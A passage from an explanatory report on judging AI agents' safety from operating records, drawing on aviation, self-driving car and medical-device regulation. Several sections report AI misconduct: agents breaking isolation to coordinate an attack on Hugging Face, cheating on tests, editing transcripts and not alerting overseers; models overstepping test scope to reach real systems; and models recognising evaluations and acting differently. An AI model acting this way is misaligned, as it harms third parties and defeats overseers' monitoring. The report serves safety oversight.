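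After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, the assessor's confidence that the car meets the requirement in summer is 0.844. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises it only to about 0.899. About 120 more failure-free summer scenarios would have the same effect, so each winter scenario is worth roughly an eighth of a new summer one. More winter driving would add little, because the initial beliefs, including the 90% confidence in the comparison, limit how far it can raise the assessor's confidence. Salako and colleagues' formula gives lower values for the same beliefs, about 0.83 and 0.85, so the winter record may help even less.

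An operator close to this ceiling will learn more from a short trial in the new conditions, or from better evidence of how the old and new conditions compare. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues kept the car's software fixed and left updates to future work. When an update coincides with a new use, the operator needs a reason to expect that the updated software in its new use will be no worse than before. The operator also has to recalculate Bishop and colleagues' confidence horizon after such a change.

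### From one agent to a team

The coding company might next replace its agent with a team of agents that all run on the same model. Experiments give good reason to doubt that the team is at least as safe as one agent.

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, asked single agents and teams to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. It could not do both, so the agents had to choose how much safety to give up. Each team had eight coders and a manager that divided the work into eight parts.

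With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the teams' programs caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than single agents' programs. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the others had gaps of 12 to 17. A model's capability did not predict how much less safe its teams would be than single agents on a task, and neither did its result on the other task.

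The agents in a team tended to keep to their own parts of the work. They were less likely than a single agent to test the complete sepsis program, discover that it missed patients and try to fix it. Across the five models, single agents caught an average of 24 points more cases than teams, but accounting for those three behaviours reduced the difference to 4 points. The language model that labelled the behaviours from transcripts had access to each run's outcome, which may have influenced its labels even though it had to quote evidence for each one. On the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

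Group chats and reviews by other agents did not reliably make the teams safer. The most reliable remedy combined a written statement of the safety requirements with a safety lead, an agent responsible for the whole system and allowed to change any part of it. This brought the sepsis results back to about the level of a single agent and worked almost as well on the news task for four of the five models.

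These gaps can't be applied directly to ordinary coding, because Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Anthropic's models, chose software tasks on which earlier research had already found a gap, and made safety compete with another goal. But the results undermine the assumption that a team is no worse than one agent, and the coding company would need that assumption to carry over its record. Pan and colleagues also cite experiments in which agents in some hierarchies exceeded their permissions more often as they passed work through more layers, even when they completed more of it.

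The company should therefore treat the team as a new system and begin by reviewing its finished work. Approving each agent's part separately would not be enough, because the most serious failures may appear only when the parts are combined.

### Checking whether an update helped

Pan and colleagues' proposal for self-modifying agents applies equally to ordinary updates. Retraining, new instructions and tighter permissions count as repairs, and the operator compares the failure rate before and after each one. The log continues across versions, so a vendor cannot erase old failures by renaming the product. The operator must show that an update helped before taking credit for it. In medicine, regulators can approve a plan for certain device changes in advance.

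Comparing failure rates before and after an update can take a long time. Suppose the agent had six serious failures in 3,000 changes before an update and 12 in the 3,000 after it. The rate seems to have doubled, but if the update had no effect, chance would produce an increase at least that large about 12% of the time. With 20 failures in 10,000 changes before and 40 in 10,000 after, that probability falls below 1%. At 1,000 changes a month, the coding company would need ten months after the update to reach 10,000 changes, and by then it would probably have installed another update. Sharing logs with similar companies would shorten the wait.

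When the company compares results from before and after an update, it can also mistake a change in the work for an effect of the update. It can avoid this by running both versions for a while and assigning each task to one of them at random. To test a repair for one fault, the company should count only the situations that used to trigger that fault. If the agent used to delete the wrong records once in 500 database changes, the company needs to see about 1,500 of these changes without that failure to conclude with 95% confidence that the rate has fallen. Routine edits don't count toward the 1,500 because they don't test the repair.

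The worst failures are too rare for any of these comparisons to detect, so the company has to rely on more frequent warning signs, such as blocked commands and changes that reviewers send back. It should also keep the previous version ready to use, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. The earlier version's record still applies after a rollback, as long as the work has not changed in the meantime.

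## Failures that a good record can hide

Even if the coding company neither updates its agent nor changes its work, a long clean record can make the agent look safer than it is. Perhaps nobody has seriously attacked it yet, or a condition that would make every copy fail has not arisen. The record may leave out failures that nobody noticed, and it may still be too short to include the worst kind of failure. The agent may also behave differently when it does not suspect that it is being tested.

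### Attackers need time to learn a system

In growth models, failures are accidents that happen when ordinary use triggers a fault. An attacker looks for faults and triggers them on purpose. Suppose one ordinary request in ten million would make the agent reveal a password. After 100,000 ordinary requests, there is a 99% chance that the agent has never revealed it. But an attacker who works out which request does it can send that request as often as they like.

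A vulnerability is a fault that an attacker can exploit. In *Familiarity Breeds Contempt*, Clark, Frei and colleagues (2010) examined 700 releases of 38 popular programs, including operating systems and web browsers. They compared the wait for each release's first publicly reported vulnerability, which they called the honeymoon, with the wait between the first and the second. The first wait was longer in 62% of releases, although the growth models predict that it will usually be shorter, because the easiest faults are still there to find. The median first wait was 110 days, and the median ratio of the first wait to the second was 1.54.

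The effect is moderate. If people found vulnerabilities at a constant rate, the first wait would be longer about half the time, and in 2001 and 2004 the share was no higher than that. Low adoption in a release's first weeks may also explain some of the honeymoon. But 77% of the first vulnerabilities also affected earlier versions, so most had gone unreported in at least one previous release. The honeymoon ratio was almost twice as high for vulnerabilities in new code as for inherited ones, which suggests attackers work faster on code they already know.

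In *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter found a decline over a longer period. They studied OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers have long made security a priority, and traced 140 vulnerabilities reported over 7.5 years to the versions that introduced them. Of these, 87 had been there since the start of the study. Reports of these original vulnerabilities fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. Of the seven growth models they tried, only Musa's logarithmic model described the data acceptably. It estimated that the rate fell from one report every 20 days at the start to one every 42 days at the end. The improvement was slow, since half of the original vulnerabilities reported took at least 2.6 years to be found.

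Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD record to 22 years in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?* and found that it was still improving. But Rescorla had earlier studied other software in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* and could not rule out that vulnerabilities were being discovered at a constant rate. Ozment and Schechter thought his data were less reliable about when each vulnerability first appeared. OpenBSD's developers also worked unusually hard on security, so its record may not be typical.

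The number of vulnerabilities that people find depends on how hard they look as well as on how many there are:

$$\text{discoveries per month} = \text{hours of searching per month} \times \text{discoveries per hour}.$$

The rate of successful attacks on an agent can rise while a growth model predicts a fall. Suppose attackers spend 100 hours a month on a new agent and find one weakness a month. A year later, engineers have fixed the easy ones, and finding another takes 1,000 hours. But by then the agent handles payments for thousands of companies, and attackers spend 20,000 hours a month on it. They now find 20 weaknesses a month, although each takes ten times as long to find.

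Neither study of old software could measure this effort. Ozment and Schechter pointed out that vulnerability reports do not record how many people searched, how long they searched or how skilled they were. A falling number of reports could therefore mean that the software had improved or that people had lost interest.

If the coding company has had no successful attacks in its first few months, it may have learned mostly how interested attackers are. It would learn more by paying skilled testers to attack the agent and recording how many hours each success takes. Schechter also proposed a market in undiscovered vulnerabilities, whose prices would roughly show how hard one is to find. The honeymoon data end in 2008, long before AI agents could search for weaknesses, so the honeymoon today is probably shorter than 110 days.

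### A million copies can share one fault

A vendor with a million copies of an agent collects experience quickly, but much of it may be the same experience repeated. In a common-cause failure, one fault makes many copies of a system fail together. Suppose two vendors each run a million copies that do one task a day. The first vendor's copies fail independently, once in 1,000 tasks. The second vendor's copies fail only on one day in 1,000, when an outside condition, such as an unusual date, makes them all fail.

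| | Independent failures | One shared fault |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Long-run average | 1 failure per 1,000 tasks | 1 failure per 1,000 tasks |
| Failures on a typical day | About 1,000 | 0 |
| Chance of 100 days without a failure | Practically zero | 90% |
| Failures on the worst of 1,000 days | About 1,100 | 1,000,000 |

The averages are the same, but the first vendor can hire enough people to handle 1,000 failures a day, while nobody could handle a million at once. The second vendor will also probably see a perfect record at first. After 100 clean days, it has 100 million tasks without a failure, and the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 failures per 100 million tasks, but the true rate is about 33,000 times higher. For this fault, the vendor has only 100 observations, one per day, which gives an upper bound of 3% per day. Adding another million copies would not lower that bound unless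 they worked under different conditions.

Shared faults also weaken a common safeguard, in which one copy of a model reviews the work of another. Suppose each copy overlooks one serious error in 100. If they overlooked errors independently, both would miss one in 10,000. But if a tenth of each copy's misses came from a weakness they share, both would miss about 11 in 10,000. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended strongly to fail together, and they warn against multiplying the reliabilities of such agents. A different model or an ordinary program might make a better reviewer, even if it is slightly less accurate by itself.

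Copies of a language model can respond differently to the same situation. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking challenge on a simulated network. UK AISI had left internet access on, and the model ran without its usual safeguards against cyberattacks. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. In a fleet of 1,000 copies facing the same situation, about 200 might do the same. The fleet's record would show no sign of this problem if no copy had ever faced that situation.

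### The break-in at Hugging Face

Agents can also influence one another. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while taking a cybersecurity test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research learned during six days at OpenAI.

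OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over about five days. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers.

Many of the agents shared part of the cause. The test mistakenly included some impossible tasks, which gave the agents assigned to them the same reason to look for a way to cheat. The behaviour then spread. More than 50 agents were using the message board within a few hours of the first message, and one became a coordinator that sent roughly a tenth of all assignments during its active periods. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) quotes an agent that recognised the attack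 as out of scope and then reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

According to Axios, only a handful of the agents considered alerting OpenAI, and none did. If each of the 1,200 had independently had a 1% chance of raising the alarm, the chance of all of them staying silent would have been about six in a million. So an operator can't assume that a large group of agents will contain at least one that reports the others.

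Like Waymo's clustered freeway incidents, the 700 participants do not count as independent failures. Without the message board, there might have been no attack, and if it had lasted longer, there might have been thousands of participants. Testing each agent alone could have revealed an inclination to cheat, but not how agents would recruit and organise one another.

The incident does not provide a failure rate for ordinary coding agents, because the test asked agents to hack software and one of the models was an internal model that OpenAI described as highly persistent. METR's numbers are also approximate, because the investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable, and the data omitted a small part of the activity.

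### Failures that enter the record as successes

A failure that nobody notices goes into the log as a success. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models were taking cybersecurity tests and had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to it. Anthropic found three of the cases in a scan of about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed them on 30 July. In August it found a fourth case, from January, in transcripts that the scan had missed, so its record of that test had been wrong for about seven months.

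Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts, using an initial filter to select 9.2 million for Claude to review. The search found the same four cases and no others as serious. That is reassuring, but a search that detects half of such cases would still find all four known ones about 6% of the time. A model may also overlook the same things as the related models whose work it reviews. UK AISI treats its counts of cheating by models as minimum figures because its monitor may miss some cases.

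An agent may falsify the record. METR found that agents in the Hugging Face incident had altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, although every alteration it saw was small. The coding company should therefore keep its log somewhere the agent cannot change it.

To estimate how many failures it has missed, the company can have two people review the same work separately. Suppose the first reviewer finds 12 serious errors, the second finds ten, and six errors are on both lists. The second reviewer caught half of the errors that the first one found, so those ten are probably about half of all the errors, which suggests a total of about 20. Together the reviewers found 16 different errors, so they missed about four. If both reviewers tend to overlook the same kinds of error, the real number is higher.

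### Rare failures that do most of the harm

A record can be accurate and still leave out most of the danger. Suppose the coding agent produces five badly formatted files per 1,000 changes, and each costs $100 to fix. It also destroys the production database once in 100,000 changes, at a cost of $10 million. Per 1,000 changes, the expected cost is $500 for the files and $100,000 for the database. The database failure accounts for more than 99% of the expected cost, but there is an 89% chance that it won't happen in a year of 12,000 changes. In most years, then, the cost in the company's records will be about 1/200 of the expected cost.

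Statisticians call harm heavy-tailed when a few extreme events account for much of the total. Thousands of successes on mild problems may then be very weak evidence about severe ones, because the causes can differ. For example, using a better template to stop an agent's formatting errors does not make the database it works on any safer. A mild failure is evidence about a severe one only if they share a cause. An agent that often writes to the wrong test database, for instance, might one day write to the wrong production database.

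For severe failures, much depends on how likely the original safety argument is to be wrong. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, consider an assessor who has confidence $p$ that the chance of an accident per use is at most $q_L$, and who is sure that it is no worse than $q_H$ even if the argument for $q_L$ is mistaken. The chance of an accident on the next use is then at most

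$$p\,q_L + (1-p)\,q_H.$$

Suppose the assessor is 99% sure that the chance is at most one in a billion, and certain that it is at most one in 1,000. The formula gives about one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the claimed figure. Nearly all of this comes from the 1% doubt, so proving a claim of one in ten billion instead, with the same 99% confidence, would make almost no difference. Bishop and colleagues mention the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as reminders of how badly wrong accepted safety assessments can be.

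Operation without accidents reduces the worst-case risk, but slowly. In another of their examples, the assessor is 80% sure that the chance of an accident is at most one in 100,000. The assessor needs 1,000 uses without an accident to accept even one in 10,000 as an upper limit.

Bishop and colleagues recommend studying how often past safety claims were wrong, and by how much, and using layers of defence so that safety does not depend on one claim. The coding company could start by making the worst failure less harmful. If a tested backup reduced the cost of losing the database from $10 million to $10,000, the expected cost would fall from $100,000 to $100 per 1,000 changes. The company could get most of that benefit without knowing the failure rate more precisely.

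### Good behaviour during a test

A language model can sometimes detect that it is being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

This kind of suspicion has become more common. According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested in 10% to 15% of behavioural audits, compared with 1% to 3% for earlier models. These audits differ from UK AISI's tests, so the figures do not give a precise trend. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) wrote *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind UK AISI's post. They concluded that many of the properties that let people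 monitor models were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

A model may behave well only because it suspects it is being tested. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates AI models, argues that a model that can both deceive and recognise tests could appear harmless in evaluations and act differently in use.

Suppose an operator is 90% sure that a model behaves the same whether or not it suspects a test. The operator gives the other 10% to the possibility that the model behaves perfectly when it suspects a test and otherwise does something seriously wrong once in 100 tasks. If the model passes 1,000 tests without suspecting any of them, the operator can practically dismiss the second possibility. But if it suspects a test in 960 of them, only the other 40 provide evidence, and the bad model would have a 67% chance of passing all 40. The operator's doubt then falls only from 10% to about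 7%. Fewer than 40 tests may actually provide evidence, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

The 96% figure does not show that Mythos 5.2 behaved better because of its suspicions. A model can consider that it might be in a test, decide that it cannot be sure, and do what it would have done anyway. Anthropic took readings of the model's internal activity and found that awareness of being tested seemed to shape a real choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses this work and mainly criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, the model's behaviour changed.

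Suspecting a test can also make a model behave worse. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the UK AISI test in which Mythos 5 had tried to attack real people. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of a simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it would say that attacking would harm real people. The researchers therefore advise evaluators to take bad behaviour in a test seriously even if the model seems to believe that nothing is real.

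One response is to make tests harder for models to recognise. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes simulated work that no tested model could reliably distinguish from records of real deployments. But this may not work as well with later models. When UK AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, neither spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research, but the institute said it could not rule out that they behaved well because they had recognised the evaluation.

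Real use avoids part of the problem, because a model doing ordinary work will sometimes believe that nobody is testing or watching it. Even if it suspected a test in 96% of real tasks, a million tasks would include 40,000 in which it did not. A clean record on those 40,000 would be much stronger evidence than 40 clean tests. If the model could never tell tests from real work, it would also have a reason to behave well in both.

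This evidence is only as reliable as the operator's ability to detect failures. A model that misbehaves when it appears to be unmonitored will tend to do so where its operator is least likely to notice, and the log may record those tasks as successes. It might also misbehave only when given a rare opportunity that routine work does not provide. The coding company can reduce the first problem by recording everything the agent does and later reviewing a random sample, so that nothing in a task reveals whether someone will check it.

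Researchers can also test whether a model behaves well only because it suspects it is being tested. They alter its internal activity to make it less inclined to treat a situation as a test, then compare its behaviour with and without the change. If a model fails two of 1,000 tests normally but 30 of 1,000 after the change, the original result is a poor guide to its unobserved work. If the two rates are about the same, the original result deserves more weight, although the alteration could affect behaviour in other ways or fail to remove all of the suspicion. These experiments require access to the model's internal workings, which the coding company and most outside evaluators do not have. Apollo Research argues that evaluators need this access because without it they may soon struggle to verify safety claims about the most capable models.

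## How regulators tie permission to a record

Regulators of aircraft, cars and medical devices also have to act on records that may not reveal serious failures. Under some of their rules, they already widen or withdraw permission in response to evidence. Aviation has the longest experience of this and the clearest numbers.

### Twin-engine jets

A twin-engine airliner can fly on one engine, but if the second fails over an ocean, it has nowhere to land. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, therefore requires these aircraft to stay close enough to a suitable airport to reach it within 60 minutes on one engine, unless it grants special approval. The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS and Polar Operations)* (2008) dates this rule to 1953. Flights beyond the limit are called extended operations, or ETOPS.

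The FAA has raised the limit in steps. Its *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007) describes approvals for 75 minutes in the Caribbean in 1977, up to 120 minutes from 1985 and up to 180 minutes from 1988. In 2011 some versions of the Boeing 777 gained approval for 330 minutes, according to AIN's *Boeing To Offer up to 330-Minute ETOPS on 777* (2011).

Each step depends partly on how often the engines shut down in flight. The FAA's *Appendix K*, which covers the approval of aircraft designs, normally requires 250,000 engine-hours of service across all airlines and sets a maximum shutdown rate for each limit. A twin-engine aircraft adds two engine-hours for every hour it flies.

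A simple calculation shows why the shutdown rate matters so much. Suppose each engine shuts down at a rate of $r$ per hour, independently of the other, and the nearest airport is $D$ hours away. In each hour of flight, the chance that one engine shuts down and the other then fails before landing is about

$$2r \times rD = 2r^2D.$$

| Flying time to an airport | Maximum shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours | Shutdowns in 250,000 engine-hours at that rate | Double failures per billion flight hours, by the formula |
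| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 120 minutes | 0.05 | 12.5 | 10 |
| 180 minutes | 0.02 | 5 | 2.4 |
| More than 180 minutes (here 330) | 0.01 | 2.5 | 1.1 |

The last column overstates the risk of independent failures, because it assumes the aircraft is always as far from an airport as the rules allow. For 120-minute approval, the FAA also wants a list of repairs that should bring the rate down to 0.02.

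At the 180-minute standard, a twin-engine plane would lose both engines about once in 400 million flight hours, which is far too rare to measure before approval. Single-engine shutdowns are usually harmless and common enough to count, so the FAA counts those instead.

Five shutdowns still give only a rough estimate. If an engine has five in 250,000 hours, its true rate could be from about 0.006 to 0.047 per 1,000 hours. The FAA compares the measured rate with the limit and does not ask for an upper bound on the true rate, so an engine with a true rate of 0.03 would have about a 24% chance of meeting the 0.02 standard. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate was no higher than 0.02, a fleet could have at most one shutdown in those hours.

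The formula also assumes that the engines fail independently. If one shutdown in 1,000 had a cause that also stopped the other engine, there would be 40 such double failures per billion flight hours at the 180-minute standard, about 17 times the figure in the table. A mechanic could cause one by making the same mistake on both engines. The FAA therefore tells airlines to avoid scheduling identical work on both engines during one visit, and to use separate technicians or extra supervision when they can't avoid it. In 1996, crews on two 777 flights shut down engines because of a mistake with plastic shipping caps during an upgrade to the oil lines.

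An airline needs its own permission, separate from the aircraft's approval, to fly the aircraft far from an airport. It normally needs 12 months' experience with the aircraft before it can fly up to 120 minutes from an airport, and another 12 months at that limit before it can fly up to 180. But the FAA can accept other evidence of competence, and by 2008 it had granted most of the later approvals through a faster route that did not require this experience.

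After approval, each airline tracks its own engine shutdown rate over the previous 12 months. If an airline with 180-minute approval exceeds 0.03 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours, it must investigate and report to the FAA within 30 days. A small fleet can easily exceed this threshold by chance. Five twin-engine aircraft that each fly 4,000 hours a year accumulate 40,000 engine-hours, so two shutdowns give a rate of 0.05. Even if the airline's true rate is 0.02, it has about a 19% chance of two or more shutdowns in a year.

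For that reason, among others, the FAA does not revoke an airline's approval solely because of a high rate. It looks for the cause and may shorten the airline's limit if poor maintenance or operating practices are to blame. If the rate rises across all airlines, the FAA asks the manufacturers for repairs and can withdraw the aircraft's approval for extended operations.

Under this system, extended twin-engine flights grew from fewer than 1,000 a month in 1985 to more than 1,000 a day in 2004, while the engine shutdown rate fell to less than half its 1980s level. Engines would probably have improved without the rules, but the requirement to find and correct the causes of shutdowns gave manufacturers and airlines a strong reason to improve them.

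### Approving the 777 before it had a record

Boeing wanted the 777 to be allowed to fly up to 180 minutes from an airport as soon as it entered service, before it had a service record. The FAA's *Special Conditions* (1994) set out what Boeing had to do instead of building that record. Boeing had to design the engines to avoid shutdowns, whereas earlier rules had required only that the aircraft survive one. It also had to correct the causes of past shutdowns on its other aircraft. It had to run extra tests, with failures no more numerous or severe than the FAA would expect from aircraft already approved for 180 minutes, and to report and resolve safety problems before and after approval.

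The tests included 3,000 simulated flights on one engine of each type and 1,000 flights by a complete aircraft. The FAA chose these tests to find early-life failures. On the aircraft it had already evaluated, 99% of the problems that caused shutdowns had appeared within 3,000 flights.

One critic objected that no test programme could demonstrate such a low shutdown rate statistically. The FAA agreed and set no numerical rate for the tests. Even if all 1,000 flights had lasted three hours, they would have totalled only 6,000 engine-hours. With no shutdowns in that time, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 0.5 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours, 25 times the 180-minute standard. European regulators were more cautious. According to the journalist Norris, they would allow only 120 minutes at first, and wanted 50,000 engine-hours of acceptable service before approving 180 minutes for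 the version with General Electric engines.

In a Federal Register review (2003), the FAA reported that none of the three original engine types had a shutdown in its first year of service. Their shutdown rates later peaked at 0.018, 0.021 and 0.016 per 1,000 engine-hours, so the approval turned out reasonably well, though with little margin. Airlines discovered significant design problems in all three types after approval.

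The tests could have revealed most of the early engine problems. When engineers took the test engines apart, they noted conditions that later caused shutdowns or diversions in service, but they classed these conditions as minor and did not investigate how they might develop. The FAA responded by requiring a complete inspection of the test engine and an analysis of anything abnormal. It also stopped treating the aircraft's test flights as a demonstration of reliability. Only 91 of the 1,000 flights had lasted two hours or more, and the FAA now wanted long flights and diversions in realistic conditions.

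Boeing's next-generation 737 shows that a short clean record can be misleading. The FAA had agreed to consider the plane for 120-minute approval after 15,000 engine-hours in service, because Boeing had used a similar design and test process. The fleet reached that total in April 1998 without an engine shutdown. The first shutdown came on 9 May, after about 30,000 engine-hours, while the FAA was still completing its assessment. Five more followed by the end of July, and the shutdown rate peaked at 0.085 per 1,000 engine-hours, well above the limit of 0.05.

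This was bad luck for Boeing but not statistically surprising, because an engine with a true shutdown rate of 0.085 has about a 28% chance of completing 15,000 hours without one. The FAA waited until Boeing and the engine maker had brought the three causes of the six shutdowns under control. It approved the aircraft after about a year in service, when the fleet had passed 300,000 engine-hours and the shutdown rate was down to 0.02.

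The FAA concluded that testing without significant failures is not enough to assure a suitable design. It continued to allow early approval, relying on prompt reports and its power to order repairs or withdraw permission. It also warned that a rapidly growing fleet can produce new failures faster than engineers can correct the old ones.

### California's test miles

California sets a minimum test distance rather than a failure rate. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes the rules the state adopted on 28 April 2026. A company must first test with a safety driver, then without one, and only then apply to offer a commercial service. Each test phase requires at least 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones. The company must also describe its safety case, which is a structured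 argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough.

If a car drives 50,000 miles without a given type of event, the 95% upper bound on that event's rate is 3 / 50,000, or about one per 16,700 miles. For a heavy vehicle after 500,000 miles, the bound is about one per 167,000 miles. American drivers have about one death per 92 million miles, so for deaths, the car's bound is about 5,500 times the human rate. A car 100 times as deadly as a human driver would have about a 95% chance of completing the 50,000 miles without killing anyone.

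The claim about deaths therefore has to rest on the safety case. In Zhao and colleagues' example, the assessor began 90% sure that the car was far safer than human drivers. By the paper's formula, 50,000 miles without a death would raise the guaranteed confidence that the car is at least as safe as human drivers to only 90.005%.

The test miles are more useful for common events. At their 2017 to 2019 rates, Waymo would have had about four disengagements in 50,000 miles and Zoox about 30. A regulator could learn something from their causes and from whether they recurred after a repair. *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles*, a summary by the law firm Sidley, notes that no other state requires a set number of test miles and cites the objection that so few miles cannot prove safety. That objection would be decisive if the miles were California's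 only evidence.

How well the safety case fills the gap depends on how closely the state examines it. Covington, another law firm, says the safety case must cover at least 14 safety areas and the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) can bring in outside experts. But the DMV must decide whether a vehicle poses an "unreasonable risk", a term the rules do not define. The DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* says companies must describe how their evidence supports the argument but need not submit all the evidence. An assessor who sees only the description will have trouble justifying a strong prior belief in the vehicle's safety.

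According to the same document, the DMV dropped disengagement reports because they included precautionary and routine interventions and so gave little insight into safety. Companies must now report cases in which a test driver takes over because a malfunction prevents the system from driving reliably. They must also report miles driven, collisions, hard braking and immobilised vehicles. The mileage makes it possible to calculate rates, but these are not comparable with the disengagement rates of earlier years because the definition has changed.

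### Smaller penalties and the suspension of Cruise

Under the new rules, police can issue a notice of noncompliance when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. The company has 72 hours to report the notice to the DMV, or 24 if the officer marks the case as dangerous. The DMV can demand more information, and it can limit the size of a company's fleet or where, how fast and in what weather its cars drive. In the most serious cases it can suspend or revoke the permit. The freeway ban on Waymo in November 2026 shows the advantage of a narrow penalty, since the cars could still use city streets, where they had a good injury record.

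Cruise went through something like a two-step demotion in 2023. In August, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine in San Francisco, the DMV asked the company to halve its driverless fleet. Cruise agreed to run no more than 50 cars by day and 150 at night. On 2 October, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over.

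On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for commercial service and driverless testing, but let it continue testing with safety drivers. The main reasons the DMV gave were that the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The DMV said Cruise had not initially shown it the part of the video in which the car dragged the woman. Cruise disputed this, but later admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report about the crash.

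The DMV had good reasons to act after one crash, even though Cruise had driven millions of miles without a driver and a single crash is too little evidence to estimate a failure rate. The crash revealed a specific fault, since the car had moved off without recognising that a person was underneath it, and every car with the same software could have done the same. Cruise's misleading account also made the rest of its record less trustworthy, because the company had supplied much of that record.

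The DMV set no fixed length for the suspension. Cruise had to show the DMV that it had solved the problems, which amounts to requalification. General Motors, which owned Cruise, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, before Cruise had resumed driverless service.

### Planned changes to medical AI

Medical regulators have focused more on what happens when software changes. A manufacturer normally needs a new review by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. In December 2022, Congress gave manufacturers an alternative, the predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer describes future changes in its application, and if the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can later make those changes without applying again.

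The FDA's guidance for AI devices, finalised in December 2024, asks manufacturers for a plan that lists the changes they intend to make, specifies how they will develop, test and release each one, and assesses the benefits and risks. The device must keep its intended use. A change that falls outside the plan or fails its tests cannot go ahead under the plan.

Passing a test can be weak evidence that a retrained program is accurate enough. Suppose the plan for a program that detects strokes on brain scans requires every retrained version to find at least 90% of 500 new stroke cases. A version that finds 455, or 91%, would pass, although its true detection rate could easily be 89%. It would have to find about 462 to show with 95% confidence that its true rate is above 90%.

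If each version's detection rate may be up to 2 percentage points lower than the previous version's, five updates could lower it by 10 points without any single update failing. In *Approval policies for modifications to machine learning-based software as a medical device*, Jean Feng, Emerson and Simon (2021) found that this gradual decline happened regularly in simulations of approval policies that did not control the rate of errors. A plan can prevent much of it by comparing every version with the original as well as with the previous one.

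Once a device is on sale, its manufacturer must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the FDA, usually within 30 days of learning about them. The public database of these reports does not record how often people use each device, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from it. Many AI device failures probably go unreported. If a program misses a tumour, the doctor may not find out for months, and may then have no reason to blame the program.

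Studies have found weak follow-up of AI medical devices. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic et al., 2025) examined the reports for about 950 devices and judged the reporting system insufficient for assessing their safety and effectiveness. *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan et al., 2024) examined the approval documents of 692 devices and found that only 9% included a prospective study for surveillance after approval.

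*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee and colleagues, 2025) found 182 recalls affecting 60 of 950 devices, with about 43% of the recalls coming within a year of authorisation. Many of the devices were too new to have had later recalls, so this figure alone can't show that failures are concentrated early in a device's life. A fair comparison would divide the recalls at each age by the number of devices that had reached that age.

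### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act sets its requirements mainly by what a system is for. Its most detailed rules apply to high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to choose job applicants. The provider of such a system must have a plan for collecting and analysing data on the system's performance throughout its life. The provider must also report serious incidents to national authorities, generally within 15 days of learning of them, but within 10 days for a death and 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Organisations that use the system must also monitor it and tell the provider about serious incidents.

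A substantial modification, meaning a change that affects the system's compliance or its intended purpose, requires a new assessment. As with the FDA's plans, changes that the provider specified in advance and included in the original assessment do not count.

Most of these duties do not yet apply. They were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as hiring and education, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws.

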